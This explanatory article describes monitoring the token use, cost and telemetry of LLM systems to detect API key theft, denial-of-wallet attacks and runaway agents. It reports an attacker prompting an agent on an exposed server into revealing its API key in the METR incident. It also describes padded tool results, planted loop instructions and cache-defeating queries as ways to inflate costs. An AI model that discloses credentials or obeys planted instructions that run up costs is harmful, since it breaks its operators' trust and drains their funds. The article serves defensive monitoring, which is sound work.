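# Monitoring the cost and resource use of LLM systems to detect attacks and faults

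## What LLM systems consume, and why attacks change it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies build LLMs into customer-service assistants, coding tools and search systems. Each use consumes resources that can be counted, such as text processed, processor time, documents fetched from storage and calls to other software. Most operators count these because they have to pay for them, but they can also use the counts to detect attacks and faults. A thief with access to a model will run it, and a program stuck in a loop will keep running up charges for text that nobody reads. Both change how much the system consumes, sometimes before anyone notices another symptom. Resource monitoring for security means recording consumption as it happens and raising an alarm when it leaves its usual range.

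### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer types "Where is my refund?" into an online shop's support assistant. Models process text as tokens, units that are often shorter than a word, and providers bill by the token. Say the question and a line or two of earlier chat come to 50 tokens. Before calling the model, the shop's software adds a 1,450-token system prompt, which holds the shop's standing instructions on tone, refund rules and available tools. The software also searches the shop's help articles and copies the closest matches into the input, a step called retrieval, which adds another 2,500 tokens. The model therefore receives 4,000 tokens, only 50 of which come from the conversation. Web search adds input in much the same way. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list, defines search content tokens as text from the search index that goes to the model alongside the prompt.

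All of this has to fit in the context window, the most text a model can process in one request. Windows have become very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with double the price per input token for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

The software sends the input to the model's provider through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program calls another), along with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can spend the account's money. The provider runs the model on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. The chips first process the whole input, a phase called prefill, and then generate the output one token at a time, a phase called decode. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) found in *A Year in LLM Serving* that the wait for the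 first token grows mainly with the length of the input, while the total duration grows with the length of the output.

The model first outputs a tool call, a 50-token request to look up the order in the shop's database. The shop's software runs the lookup and gets back a 300-token record. Many systems connect models to data sources like this one through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a developer exposes data through an MCP server, and an AI application connects to that server as an MCP client.

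Now the software calls the model a second time. The model needs the earlier text to make sense of the record, so the second input contains the original 4,000 tokens, the tool call and the record, for a total of 4,350 tokens. If the provider has cached its calculations for the text it already processed, it charges a lower rate for those tokens. The model then produces 450 reasoning tokens, in which it works through the problem, and a 200-token answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the API does not show reasoning tokens, but they take up space in the context window and the customer pays for them. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives an example in which 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens.

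The refund question has used 8,350 input tokens and 700 output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's prices as $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. The exchange would cost about 9.5 cents without caching, or about 6.4 cents if the cache covers the 4,000 repeated tokens, excluding any fee for writing to the cache. The customer's words account for less than a tenth of a cent. Nearly all the cost comes from text the customer didn't type, so an attacker who can alter a help article or a database reply can change the bill without using the chat box.

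### Why requests vary so much in cost

Two requests to an LLM can require very different amounts of work, so a count of requests is not a fair measure of load, as it is on an ordinary website, where two requests for the same page take roughly the same work. Nixon and colleagues studied every text request to one commercial platform over a year, a total of 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. Inputs ranged from about 100 tokens to about 100,000, and most outputs were between 10 and 1,000 tokens. The averages work out to roughly 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens, but the ranges are too wide to draw many conclusions from them. Daily requests and daily tokens did not rise and fall together, so the number of requests could stay steady while the amount of work changed. OpenAI also warns developers that the size of an input does not help predict the size of the output.

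Agents widen the range further. An agent is a model run in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results until a task is done. All the model and tool calls made for one task form a session. In the refund example the session had two model calls; an agent repairing software may make dozens, and each call usually carries the results of the earlier ones. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, set out the arithmetic. Let *P* be the size of the first input, *T* the average size of a tool result and *N* the number of model calls. The first call costs *P* tokens of input, the second *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and the total is

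*N* × *P* + *T* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2.

With *P* at 4,000 and *T* at 2,000, ten calls use 130,000 input tokens and twenty calls use 460,000. Even without an attacker, doubling the number of calls multiplies the input by about 3.5.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, mostly from 2025, four times each on 500 software-repair problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code. On the same problem, the most expensive of the four runs cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. Expensive runs were no more likely to succeed than runs of moderate cost. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly, which suggests that much of the variation is waste.

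Settings and wording also affect cost. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran a newer model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five coding tasks. Raising its thinking effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the average cost of a run from $0.117 to $0.561. Cutting a full task description down to a bare user story added 29.7% to the cost. An employee could make either change during ordinary work without thinking of it as a change to the system.

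Cost is also not always proportional to token count. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because 96.3% of the input came from the cache at a discount. Bai and colleagues found that input made up most of the cost even with caching. The two results are compatible because, as Smékal points out, the split depends on the price list and on how often the cache works. At Fable 5.2's prices, fresh input costs 40 times as much as cached input. A small edit near the top of a system prompt can stop the cache from recognising the text below it, which sharply increases the cost while the token count stays flat.

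### Who pays

Under usage pricing, the customer pays for every token, so abuse directly increases the bill. OpenAI charges separate rates for input, cached input and output tokens, and some tools also carry a fee per call.

A flat subscription moves that risk to the provider, which protects itself with usage limits. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, notes that ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans include GPT-6 Astra at no extra charge, up to a weekly or monthly cap on messages. A thief who gets into such an account uses up the allowance without changing the invoice, so the owner's first sign of trouble may be that ChatGPT stops answering. Free credits also hide abuse until they run out, because the amount due stays at zero while the credit balance shrinks.

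An organisation that runs a model on its own GPUs has already paid for them, whether they are busy or idle. Extra work shows up as queues and slow answers, or as more machines if the organisation rents capacity on demand. A monitor that tracks only spending would miss the extra work, at least at first.

### Denial of wallet

Attackers could exploit usage pricing before LLMs were in wide use. In serverless computing, a developer uploads a small program, called a function, and a cloud provider runs it whenever a request arrives, using as many machines as the traffic needs. The provider charges for the running time. A traditional denial-of-service attack sends enough requests to overload the victim's servers and stop the service. A serverless platform can handle the same flood by adding machines, which keeps the service running but increases the victim's bill.

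*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defines this attack as "the intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" until inflated bills exhaust the victim's finances. The name had already appeared in a report on serverless risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2008 description of "Economic Denial of Sustainability", in which attackers exploit a cloud system's automatic scaling to raise its costs.

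Kelly and colleagues made two points that also apply to LLMs. A denial-of-wallet attack does not have to overwhelm the system, so it can run for months at a rate low enough to pass for real customers. A hard limit on use protects the money by refusing further requests, but the attacker then achieves an ordinary denial of service. When they wrote, Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded case of a denial-of-wallet attack. Four years later, Dorsett and colleagues still found only ten studies worth including in their review, and very little data on actual losses.

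The term has since spread beyond serverless functions to any attack that harms its victim by running up usage charges. Zhang and colleagues apply it to agents. In their scenario, an attacker without the victim's API key controls the replies of a tool that the agent already uses and pads them with extra text. The agent's software keeps the padding in the conversation, so the provider charges for it again at every later call.

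### How OWASP and MITRE classify the problem

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the tenth entry in its 2025 list of risks for LLM applications, treats denial of wallet as one case of a wider weakness, in which an application lets users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model). Its other examples include floods of inputs of varying length, inputs that keep overflowing the context window, and unusually demanding queries. In two more, an attacker collects enough answers to reproduce part of a model or to train a substitute. The seventh and last is a side-channel attack, which exploits the model's input filtering to get at its internal workings. Copying a model takes many queries, so the same missing limits that let an attacker run up a bill also allow copying. One of OWASP's fifteen recommended countermeasures is continuous monitoring for unusual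 patterns of resource use.

Unbounded consumption rose to sixth place in the new edition of the list that OWASP (2026) published in August. OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs needed to tackle the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues attack techniques in *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2026). Its matching entry, *Cost Harvesting* (AML.T0034), covers attackers who deliberately push an AI service beyond its normal load to make it more expensive to run. MITRE divides the technique by method. In *Excessive Queries*, attackers send many ordinary requests. In *Resource-Intensive Queries*, they send fewer requests that each need more computation, which may be harder to detect. In *Agentic Resource Consumption*, they push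 an agent into wasteful tool calls or endless loops, for example with a planted instruction to summarise the same text 1,000 times.

MITRE separates these attacks from resource hijacking, in which attackers use the victim's resources for their own purposes. Reselling access through a stolen key counts as hijacking, even if the victim's bill looks the same as it would after cost harvesting. The distinction depends on the attacker's motive, which usage meters don't record.

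### Four causes of abnormal use

Sorting cases by what causes the extra consumption is more practical for monitoring. In the table, an identity is the user, key, service account or agent that a call is charged to.

| Cause | What happens | Resource it tends to move first |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen access | Someone uses or resells the victim's paid model access or hardware | Model calls and tokens on one identity; GPU time on self-run hardware |
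| Inflated work | An attacker floods the system with requests, or plants text that makes each task longer | Request count, or tokens and tool calls per session |
| Bulk extraction | Someone copies out stored documents, or collects enough answers to imitate the model | Retrievals, or model calls and output tokens, on one identity |
| Faults or harmless change | A bug, a retry loop, a new release, a new setting or a busy day | Whatever the change touches, often model calls or tokens per session |

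The last row overlaps with all the others. Suppose the shop's average support session goes from 9,000 tokens to 45,000 on a Tuesday. An attacker may have padded the replies from the order database. A developer may have turned up the thinking effort, which multiplied costs almost fivefold in Smékal's tests, or a colleague may have added a very long policy document to the help articles. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, made the same point about agents in comments published by the software security firm ReversingLabs. He said that one request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, and that the budget runs out whether the cause is an attacker or a simple loop. The jump is good evidence that something changed on Tuesday, but to find the cause, an investigator has to look at which identities made the calls, which part of the session grew, and what the shop's developers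 released that morning.

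## How security monitoring differs from finance reporting

Most organisations that pay for models already have someone watching the cost, but finance teams mainly need to explain spending after it happens. Anthropic suggests that enterprise customers use its cost data to track usage between monthly invoices, match the bill to internal cost centres and set spending limits. Those jobs can usually wait a day. Security monitoring uses the same token and call data to judge whether current use is legitimate, and any delay increases the loss from a thief or a runaway agent.

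| | Finance reporting | Security monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What did this cost, and whose budget pays? | Did we expect this use, and if not, who or what is behind it? |
| Unit | Dollars after discounts | Raw tokens, calls and refused requests |
| Grain | Team or project, by month | Key, user or agent, by minute |
| Tolerable delay | Days | Minutes |
| Estimates | Acceptable until the invoice closes | Acceptable if they come early |
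| Owner | Finance team or budget holder | Security team or on-call engineer |
| Usual action | Charge a team, revise a forecast, negotiate a price | Investigate, slow the caller down, disable a key |

### What dollar figures leave out

A dollar figure can fail to show a change in use because it is a token count multiplied by a price, often with a discount taken off. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers customers an anomaly detector that works on costs after all discounts. Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data* lists free-tier resources among the items missing from cost reports for Azure, its cloud service. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* excludes one class of service, Priority Tier, from its cost figures because Anthropic bills for it differently, and directs customers to the token counts instead.

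Dollar figures can also change when use does not. For some prepaid Azure accounts, Microsoft values past use at the current price. In its example, units that a customer bought in December at $86 each appear at $100 each after a price rise on 1 January. Anyone who then compares the two months will use a December figure that is 16% too high.

Refused requests cost nothing, so they don't appear on the bill. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer describes a $6,909 bill for about a month of calls they had not made to Gemini, Google's model. Someone had used the customer's key to send more than a billion requests, and Google had refused 99% of them with error 429 (too many requests). If those numbers are right, the key received nearly 400 requests a second on average, while the charges averaged less than $10 an hour. A busy company might not notice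 those charges, but that request rate would be hard to miss on a key that nobody was supposed to be using.

The level of detail in the data also matters, because a company's total spending can hide the misuse of a single key. Suppose a company spends $5,000 a day on models, and one of its keys normally accounts for $2 of that. If a thief raises that key's spending to $200 a day, the key's spending grows 100-fold, but the company's total rises by only about 4%, which is well within normal variation for most businesses. Anthropic lets customers break token counts down by key and by minute, but it reports costs in dollars only by day. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI added the option to sort usage and costs by API key, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

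Finance teams eventually need exact figures, which take time to produce. Azure, for example, can keep adjusting a month's charges for up to 72 hours after the month ends. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google's spending caps instead use estimates at list price, without savings or credits, because Google can calculate those sooner. The estimate may be well above what the customer finally pays, but an error of 20 or 30% hardly matters when an attacker is using a stolen key at a hundred times its usual rate.

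Even a timely warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Google Cloud emails its cap notices to billing administrators and project owners, and customers cannot change the recipients. Unless one of those people forwards the message, the security team may not find out.

### The METR theft

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, lost control of a key that nobody was paying for (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon, which held a key to METR's account for publicly available models. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet, behind a Google login. The server's app was "vibe-coded" (written by an AI from the researcher's prompts), and a flaw in it silently turned the login off, leaving the server open to anyone for several days.

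METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to LLMs or agents. The attacker prompted an agent on the server to reveal its API key and installed a login key to keep access to the machine. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, an average of nearly $1,200 an hour. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so the figure is their commercial value rather than a direct loss, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

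METR gives three reasons why it did not notice:

- Its staff were used to heavy use. METR's evaluations consume large volumes of tokens, and its tests of unreleased models produce many odd rate-limit and API errors, often spurious ones. (A rate limit is a ceiling on how many requests or tokens an account can use in a given time.)
- Its internal dashboard did not show all users the data on rate-limited requests.
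- It was not paying for the tokens, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and it had no way at the time to set a spending limit on keys of this kind.

The third reason rules out finance reporting, because when nobody pays for usage, there is no bill to serve as a warning and no budget holder has reason to ask questions. METR's arrangement was unusually generous, but smaller versions of it are common. Since 28 October 2026, for example, OpenAI has let eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers claim up to $500 a month in free API credits.

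Counting tokens instead of dollars would have helped METR, though perhaps not enough. Judging by the first reason METR gave, an alarm based on volume alone would also have gone off during ordinary evaluations, and staff might have learned to ignore it. METR began its response when it recognised that the increase was not part of an evaluation. Checking each key's use against a list of planned evaluations might have helped it recognise this weeks earlier.

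METR then traced the use to the researcher's server, revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced the credentials on the server and told the AI company. METR's security consultant, Calif, checked the findings and did its own assessment. METR found no compromise beyond the one key. It has since tightened its rules on putting METR credentials on outside machines and introduced a security review for apps researchers make public. It has also expanded its logging, worked to eliminate "noise" alerts, set up monitoring for unusual use of API keys and added spend alerts to keys where possible. A spend alert would have caught this theft only if the provider counted free credits as spending.

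### What a late alarm costs

By contrast, three developers in Mexico were billed $82,314.44 after someone used their Gemini key over 48 hours in February 2026, a month before the METR theft. The team normally spent about $180 a month on Gemini. Most of the charges were for Google's Gemini 3 Pro image and text models. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* draws on a Reddit post by one of the developers, which is also the source of most of what other outlets reported.

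Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports that the thief spent roughly 455 times the team's usual monthly expense. That figure compares two days of the thief's spending with a whole month of the team's. Per hour, the team normally spent about 25 cents and the thief spent about $1,715, nearly 7,000 times as much.

Techzine reported that when the developers discovered the charges, they deleted the key, switched off the Gemini API and replaced their credentials. In its reply, Google cited shared responsibility, under which it secures the cloud and customers protect their own keys. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (5 March 2026) reported that Google had not yet adjusted the bill.

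A simple formula gives the cost of a theft like this one:

loss = hourly burn × (detection delay + response delay)

Hourly burn is the rate at which the thief spends money. The detection delay runs from the first stolen call until a person or program detects the problem, and the response delay runs from then until the calls stop. At $1,715 an hour, a detection delay of 24 hours costs about $41,000 and one of five minutes costs about $143, before any response time. If the team then needs an hour to find and disable the key, the totals rise to about $42,900 and $1,860. In the faster case, the response delay accounts for more than 90% of the loss, so cutting detection from five minutes to one would gain little until the response is faster too.

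The formula assumes that the thief spends at a steady rate. A thief who tests the key quietly before using it heavily would cost less than $41,000 on the first day, and one who starts with a burst would cost more. The press reports give only the 48-hour total, so either pattern is possible.

Cost alerts from the large cloud providers tend to arrive at the slow end of this range. AWS runs its anomaly detector about three times a day, on data that can be up to 24 hours old. AWS (2025) sped up the analysis by comparing the latest 24 hours with the same period on earlier days, instead of comparing an unfinished calendar day with complete ones. The detector still needs 10 days of history before it can detect anomalies in a newly subscribed service, five times as long as the Gemini theft lasted. It also does not cover purchases from third parties, including Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock,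 AWS's service for hosted models. AWS tells customers to set a budget for those purchases instead. It updates budgets up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that spending can pass the threshold before the notice goes out.

Azure's detector waits even longer. According to Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost*, it runs 36 hours after the end of each day, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so that the day's data is complete. A theft that starts just after midnight UTC could therefore continue for 60 hours before the detector examines it.

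Google says actual costs usually appear within a day but can take longer. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a member of a Brazilian family that runs a tyre shop writes that billing data took 10 hours to appear after someone ran up about $14,000 on the shop's key. Google has since added a tool that compares early cost signals for AI services with a project's usual daily pattern and alerts the customer before the actual costs are available (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*).

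The table applies the Gemini thief's rate to each provider's stated delay. It leaves out response time and the time spending takes to reach a threshold.

| Source of the warning or cut-off | Stated delay | Spent meanwhile at $1,715 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Azure anomaly alert | 36 to 60 hours after the use | $62,000 to $103,000 |
| AWS: anomaly alert | Up to 24 hours | Up to $41,000 |
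| Google Cloud: billing report | Usually within a day | Up to $41,000, sometimes more |
| AWS: budget update | 8 to 12 hours apart, plus billing delay | $14,000 to $21,000, plus the billing delay |
| Google AI Studio: spending cap | About 10 minutes | $286 |
| Anthropic: usage data | Typically within 5 minutes | $143 |

Anthropic's figure applies to data, which a customer still has to check. Anthropic lets customers' programs request the data once a minute, but someone has to write those programs and decide what should trigger an alarm.

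### Alerts and caps

In provider settings, "budget" and "limit" can mean either a spend alert, which notifies someone when spending reaches a threshold, or a spending cap, which stops further use. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, OpenAI continues to accept requests after sending an alert, but once spending reaches a hard limit, it refuses them until someone raises or removes the limit or a new month begins.

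Some OpenAI customers have mistaken project budgets for hard limits. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user is alarmed to learn that a budget would not stop calls, and another admits to having made the same assumption. OpenAI added hard limits for organisations and projects on 22 July 2026. It had offered hard caps before and removed them earlier in the year, according to Baker (2026) in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, a post on a software vendor's blog. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* currently also lists an error code for a monthly hard limit on a single key. A limit on one key is useful against theft because it can stop a thief without cutting off the rest of the company.

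Google offers the same choice when a customer creates a budget. According to Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts*, an alerts-only budget sends emails as spending passes each threshold. The other type pauses new use of one service in one project, but requests already in progress finish and incur charges. Google introduced caps for Gemini projects in its AI Studio on 16 March 2026, about a month after the theft in Mexico. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, say that a cap takes effect about 10 minutes after spending reaches it and that customers pay for anything spent in that time. If the Mexican team had set a $500 cap and spent nothing else that month, the thief would have reached it in about 18 minutes and spent another $286 before it took effect, less than $800 in total.

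If someone lifts a Google Cloud spending cap partway through the month, it will not take effect again that month unless they also increase the amount. A team that lifts the cap without increasing it, to restore service before finding a stolen key, would have no cap while the thief was still active.

AWS budgets send notifications by default, but a customer can attach an action, such as applying a permissions policy that blocks the creation of new resources. Stopping model calls would require a policy that denies them, and the action would still depend on budget data that is hours old. For agents, AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends checking the budget before each call instead of sending an alert afterwards.

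A monthly spending cap is a poor way to detect theft because it has to be high enough to cover a normal month's work. A company with a $50,000 cap could lose nearly all of that to a thief who starts on the first of the month. At the Gemini thief's rate, spending would reach the cap in about 29 hours. The company's own software would then stop working too, which is the denial of service that Kelly and colleagues described for serverless functions.

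### What each side can reuse

Finance teams often know who owns each cloud resource, which security teams need to know during an incident. Microsoft recommends tagging resources with an owner, a cost centre and an environment such as development, so that someone can ask the right person about an unexpected charge. An on-call engineer can use the same tags to find out whom to phone about an API key. Budgets and forecasts can also account for a jump in spending before it happens, if the finance team knows about a product launch or a large evaluation.

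Slow cost alerts are still useful as a backup. They would have come too late to stop most of the Gemini theft, but an alert that takes two days can still arrive early in a theft that costs $10 an hour for a month. Microsoft sends its anomaly email only once, when it detects the anomaly, so the email is easy to miss. Microsoft also describes how to feed these emails into Sentinel, its product for collecting and investigating security alerts, and open an incident automatically.

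Finance teams can also use the detailed counts that a security monitor collects. Counts per API key make it easier to divide a shared bill between teams, and counts per session can show that an agent has been adding to the bill by rereading the same files.

Accountants compare the provider's figures with the company's own records to check the invoice. Security teams can use the same comparison to find calls that never passed through the company's systems, since a thief with a copied key usually calls the provider directly. If the provider counts nine million tokens on a key in a day and the company's software recorded only two million, either someone else has the key or one of the company's own programs is making calls without logging them.

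## Choosing what to record, and where

A company needs its own token count to compare with the provider's. Telemetry means the measurements that a running system sends out about itself. For an LLM system, a good starting point is one small record for each model call, retrieval and tool call, plus running totals by minute. A program can check the totals quickly and raise alarms, and an investigator can then use the records to trace a jump to one user, session or tool.

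### Metrics and what they can mean

Every metric in this table can change for harmless reasons as well as hostile ones. Time to first token is the wait before the answer starts, and session depth is the number of model calls in one session.

| Metric | A rise can mean | A fall can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached input tokens | Longer prompts, padded tool results, a cache that stopped working | Less traffic, retrieval that finds nothing, text cut off by a bug |
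| Cached input tokens | Longer sessions, an agent stuck in a loop | An edited system prompt, requests written to avoid the cache |
| Output tokens, including reasoning | Higher thinking effort, prompts that force long answers, someone collecting answers in bulk | Refusals, a lower output limit, a switch to another model |
| Time to first token | Longer inputs, queues at the provider | Shorter inputs, better caching, a smaller model |
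| Total duration | Longer outputs, slow service, retries | Short answers, calls that fail at once |
| Requests | Growth, a flood, a stolen key, a retry loop | An outage, broken logging, programs that bypass the gateway |
| Errors, with rate-limit refusals (429) counted separately | A thief or a loop hitting the limit, a lower limit, a faulty release | A fixed bug, a higher limit, a library that hides its retries |
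| Retrieval calls and documents returned | A new search setting, repeated searches, bulk copying | A broken index, tighter permissions |
| Tool calls, by name and outcome | A planted instruction, retries after failures, a new feature | A tool that is down, an agent that skips its checks |
| Size of tool results | Padding by an attacker, bulk export, longer records | Empty replies, errors |
| Session depth | A loop, harder tasks, a planted instruction | An agent that gives up early, a lost session ID that splits one session into several |
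| Estimated cost | Any of the rises above, a price increase | A discount, a new model missing from the price list |

Ratios are often easier to interpret than totals, because they change less when the number of customers grows. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes signals to log for 14 kinds of threat, including the number of tool calls per user prompt. It also suggests flagging users whose cost rises well above the baseline without a matching rise in completed tasks. This requires recording whether each task succeeded, because token counts don't show that. It is a position paper that gives reasons for these signals but doesn't measure how well they work.

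In one of their examples, an attacker sends the same expensive query repeatedly, adding a random string each time so that the system treats every copy as new. The share of requests answered from the cache might then drop from 40% to 2%. The attack would defeat a cache of finished answers, which some applications keep for repeated questions. It would have little effect on a provider's input cache if the random string came at the end, because the provider could still reuse its work on all the text before it. The two caches therefore need separate counters.

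### Estimating the cost of a call

The cost of a model call depends on three token counts, each with its own price:

cost = (*U* × *p*<sub>U</sub> + *C* × *p*<sub>C</sub> + *O* × *p*<sub>O</sub>) / 1,000,000

*U* is the number of uncached input tokens, *C* the number of input tokens read from the cache and *O* the number of output tokens, including reasoning tokens. Each *p* is the matching price per million tokens. If the provider charges extra for writing to the cache, the formula needs a fourth term for those tokens. Any tool fees also need a separate term.

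In the refund example, the second model call had 350 uncached input tokens, 4,000 cached ones and 650 output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8, $0.20 and $40 per million tokens, the call cost (2,800 + 800 + 26,000) / 1,000,000 dollars, or about 3 cents.

Providers define "input tokens" differently. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) explains that OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input count, while Anthropic counts only uncached tokens and lists the cached ones separately. A chart that copies both fields would show 4,350 input tokens for the refund call at OpenAI and 350 for the same call at Anthropic. A cost program written for OpenAI's counts subtracts the cached tokens from the input to find *U*. With Anthropic's counts, it would get 350 − 4,000 = −3,650 tokens and a cost of about minus a quarter of a cent. Converting every provider's counts to the same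 definition before storing them avoids both mistakes.

The record should keep the raw counts next to the dollar estimate, because a price change can hide a change in use. Holloran recommends keeping prices in a separate table and applying them when someone runs a query, so that old records don't have to change when prices do. For security, the table also needs the date each price took effect and any conditions, such as the higher rate for very long prompts to GPT-6 Astra. Dollar estimates help in deciding which alarm to look at first, since output tokens from Fable 5.2 cost 200 times as much as the same number of tokens from its cache.

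### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for telemetry, so that programs from different makers can send data to the same monitoring tool. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for the fields in that data. Without them, one program might record "model" and another "model_name", and a search for either name would miss the other program's calls.

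OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* defines the two metrics that matter most here. `gen_ai.client.token.usage` counts tokens, labeled as input or output, and `gen_ai.client.operation.duration` measures how long each operation takes. If a program can't obtain a token count efficiently, it must not report token usage unless the user has turned on a separate token counter. If a provider reports both used and billable tokens, the program must report the billable ones.

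The token metric has some gaps for security work. Its standard labels cover the operation, provider, model and server, but not the API key or the user, so a company has to add those itself. The metric is also a histogram, which groups requests into ranges by size. Each recommended range ends at four times its starting value, so a request that grows from 5,000 tokens to 15,000 stays in the same range, and an alarm based on the number of requests in each range would miss the growth. An alarm based on the sum of tokens would detect it.

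A span records one timed step, and linked spans form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, retrievals and tool calls. A model-call span can hold the model requested, the model that answered, the token counts and the reason the model stopped. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a span for the whole agent run, with fields for the conversation and the agent's name, ID and version.

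Some useful details are off by default. A monitor for bulk copying needs the IDs of the returned documents, but a retrieval span records them only if a developer opts in. The full text of a tool result is also optional, and the conventions for tool spans list no separate field for its size. A size field is worth adding because the padding attack in *Persistent Billable State* works by making tool results longer. The field takes a few bytes and reveals none of the text.

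Sources disagree about how settled the conventions are. Business Tech Navigator presents them as a new release, while OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, writes that stability varies by section. OpenTelemetry's pages for spans and metrics are marked "Development", which means names can still change. The fields those pages mark as stable, such as the error type and server address, are general ones that also apply outside AI. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* redirects readers to a separate repository for the AI conventions. Wang (2026) writes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved in June 2026 and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Holloran wrote on 4 December that everything in it was still marked "Development".

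Field names have changed. OpenTelemetry's earlier page calls the field for tokens written to the cache `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`, while Holloran gives its name as `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`. Anhaia, in *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026*, describes a dashboard that loses 40% of its spans because one software kit calls the model field `llm.model_name`. This makes the total wrong on a finance dashboard, and in a security monitor it could exempt 40% of calls from every alarm that filters on the model's name. A company can reduce the risk by keeping its logging software on one version and raising an alarm when records arrive without an expected field.

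### One session as a trace

The refund question from the first section might produce the trace below. The times are invented but plausible, and the shop has added its own fields for the user and key. The last four spans are children of the first.

| Span | Start | Duration | Recorded details |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-helper` | 0.0 s | 10.6 s | Session s-481, user u-7203, key support-prod, agent version 3.2 |
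| `retrieval help-articles` | 0.0 s | 0.2 s | 5 documents returned |
| `chat claude-fable-5.2` | 0.2 s | 1.8 s | 4,000 input tokens, none cached; 50 output; stopped to call a tool; $0.034 |
| `execute_tool lookup_order` | 2.0 s | 0.3 s | Success; 300-token result |
| `chat claude-fable-5.2` | 2.3 s | 8.3 s | 4,350 input tokens, 4,000 cached; 650 output, 450 of them reasoning; finished; $0.030 |

Suppose an attacker had padded the order record to 20,000 tokens. The second model call would have 24,050 input tokens and cost about 19 cents instead of 3. A log of model calls alone would show the jump in input but not its source. The trace would also show that the preceding `lookup_order` span returned a result more than 60 times its usual size, so the investigator would know which tool to examine.

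Traces of this kind can break at the boundary between two programs. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* describes the problem for MCP, where an agent produces one trace and the tool's server produces another. The two join only if the agent's software passes its trace ID with the request and the server uses it. Similarly, when one agent starts others and each new agent gets its own session ID, one expensive session will look like several cheap ones.

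Holloran advises timing the whole operation, including automatic retries, because otherwise a refusal followed by a success looks like one fast call. Timing it this way gives the correct duration, but recording only a single span can hide the refusals. A security monitor should count each refused attempt separately, since refusals were the clearest sign of abuse in the $6,909 Gemini case.

Monitoring software also normally receives a span only when the step it records ends. A runaway agent may run for hours, so its `invoke_agent` span would arrive after the money was spent. The monitor should instead add up the cost of each model call as it finishes.

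### Where to collect the data

A company can count model use in its application, at a gateway, in the provider's log or on its own model server. A gateway is a server that the company routes its model calls through, and it can also block calls.

| Collection point | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Users, sessions, retrievals, tool calls and whether tasks succeeded | Programs without logging code; a copied key in use elsewhere |
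| Gateway | Every model call that passes through it, including calls it blocks | Direct calls to the provider; retrievals and tools that run inside the application |
| Provider log | Every call charged to the company's account with that provider, including a thief's | The users behind a shared key; tools on the company's own machines; other providers |
| Model server | Every request to a model the company runs itself, with queues and generation speed | Models hosted elsewhere; the user, unless the request carries an ID; other work on the same GPUs |

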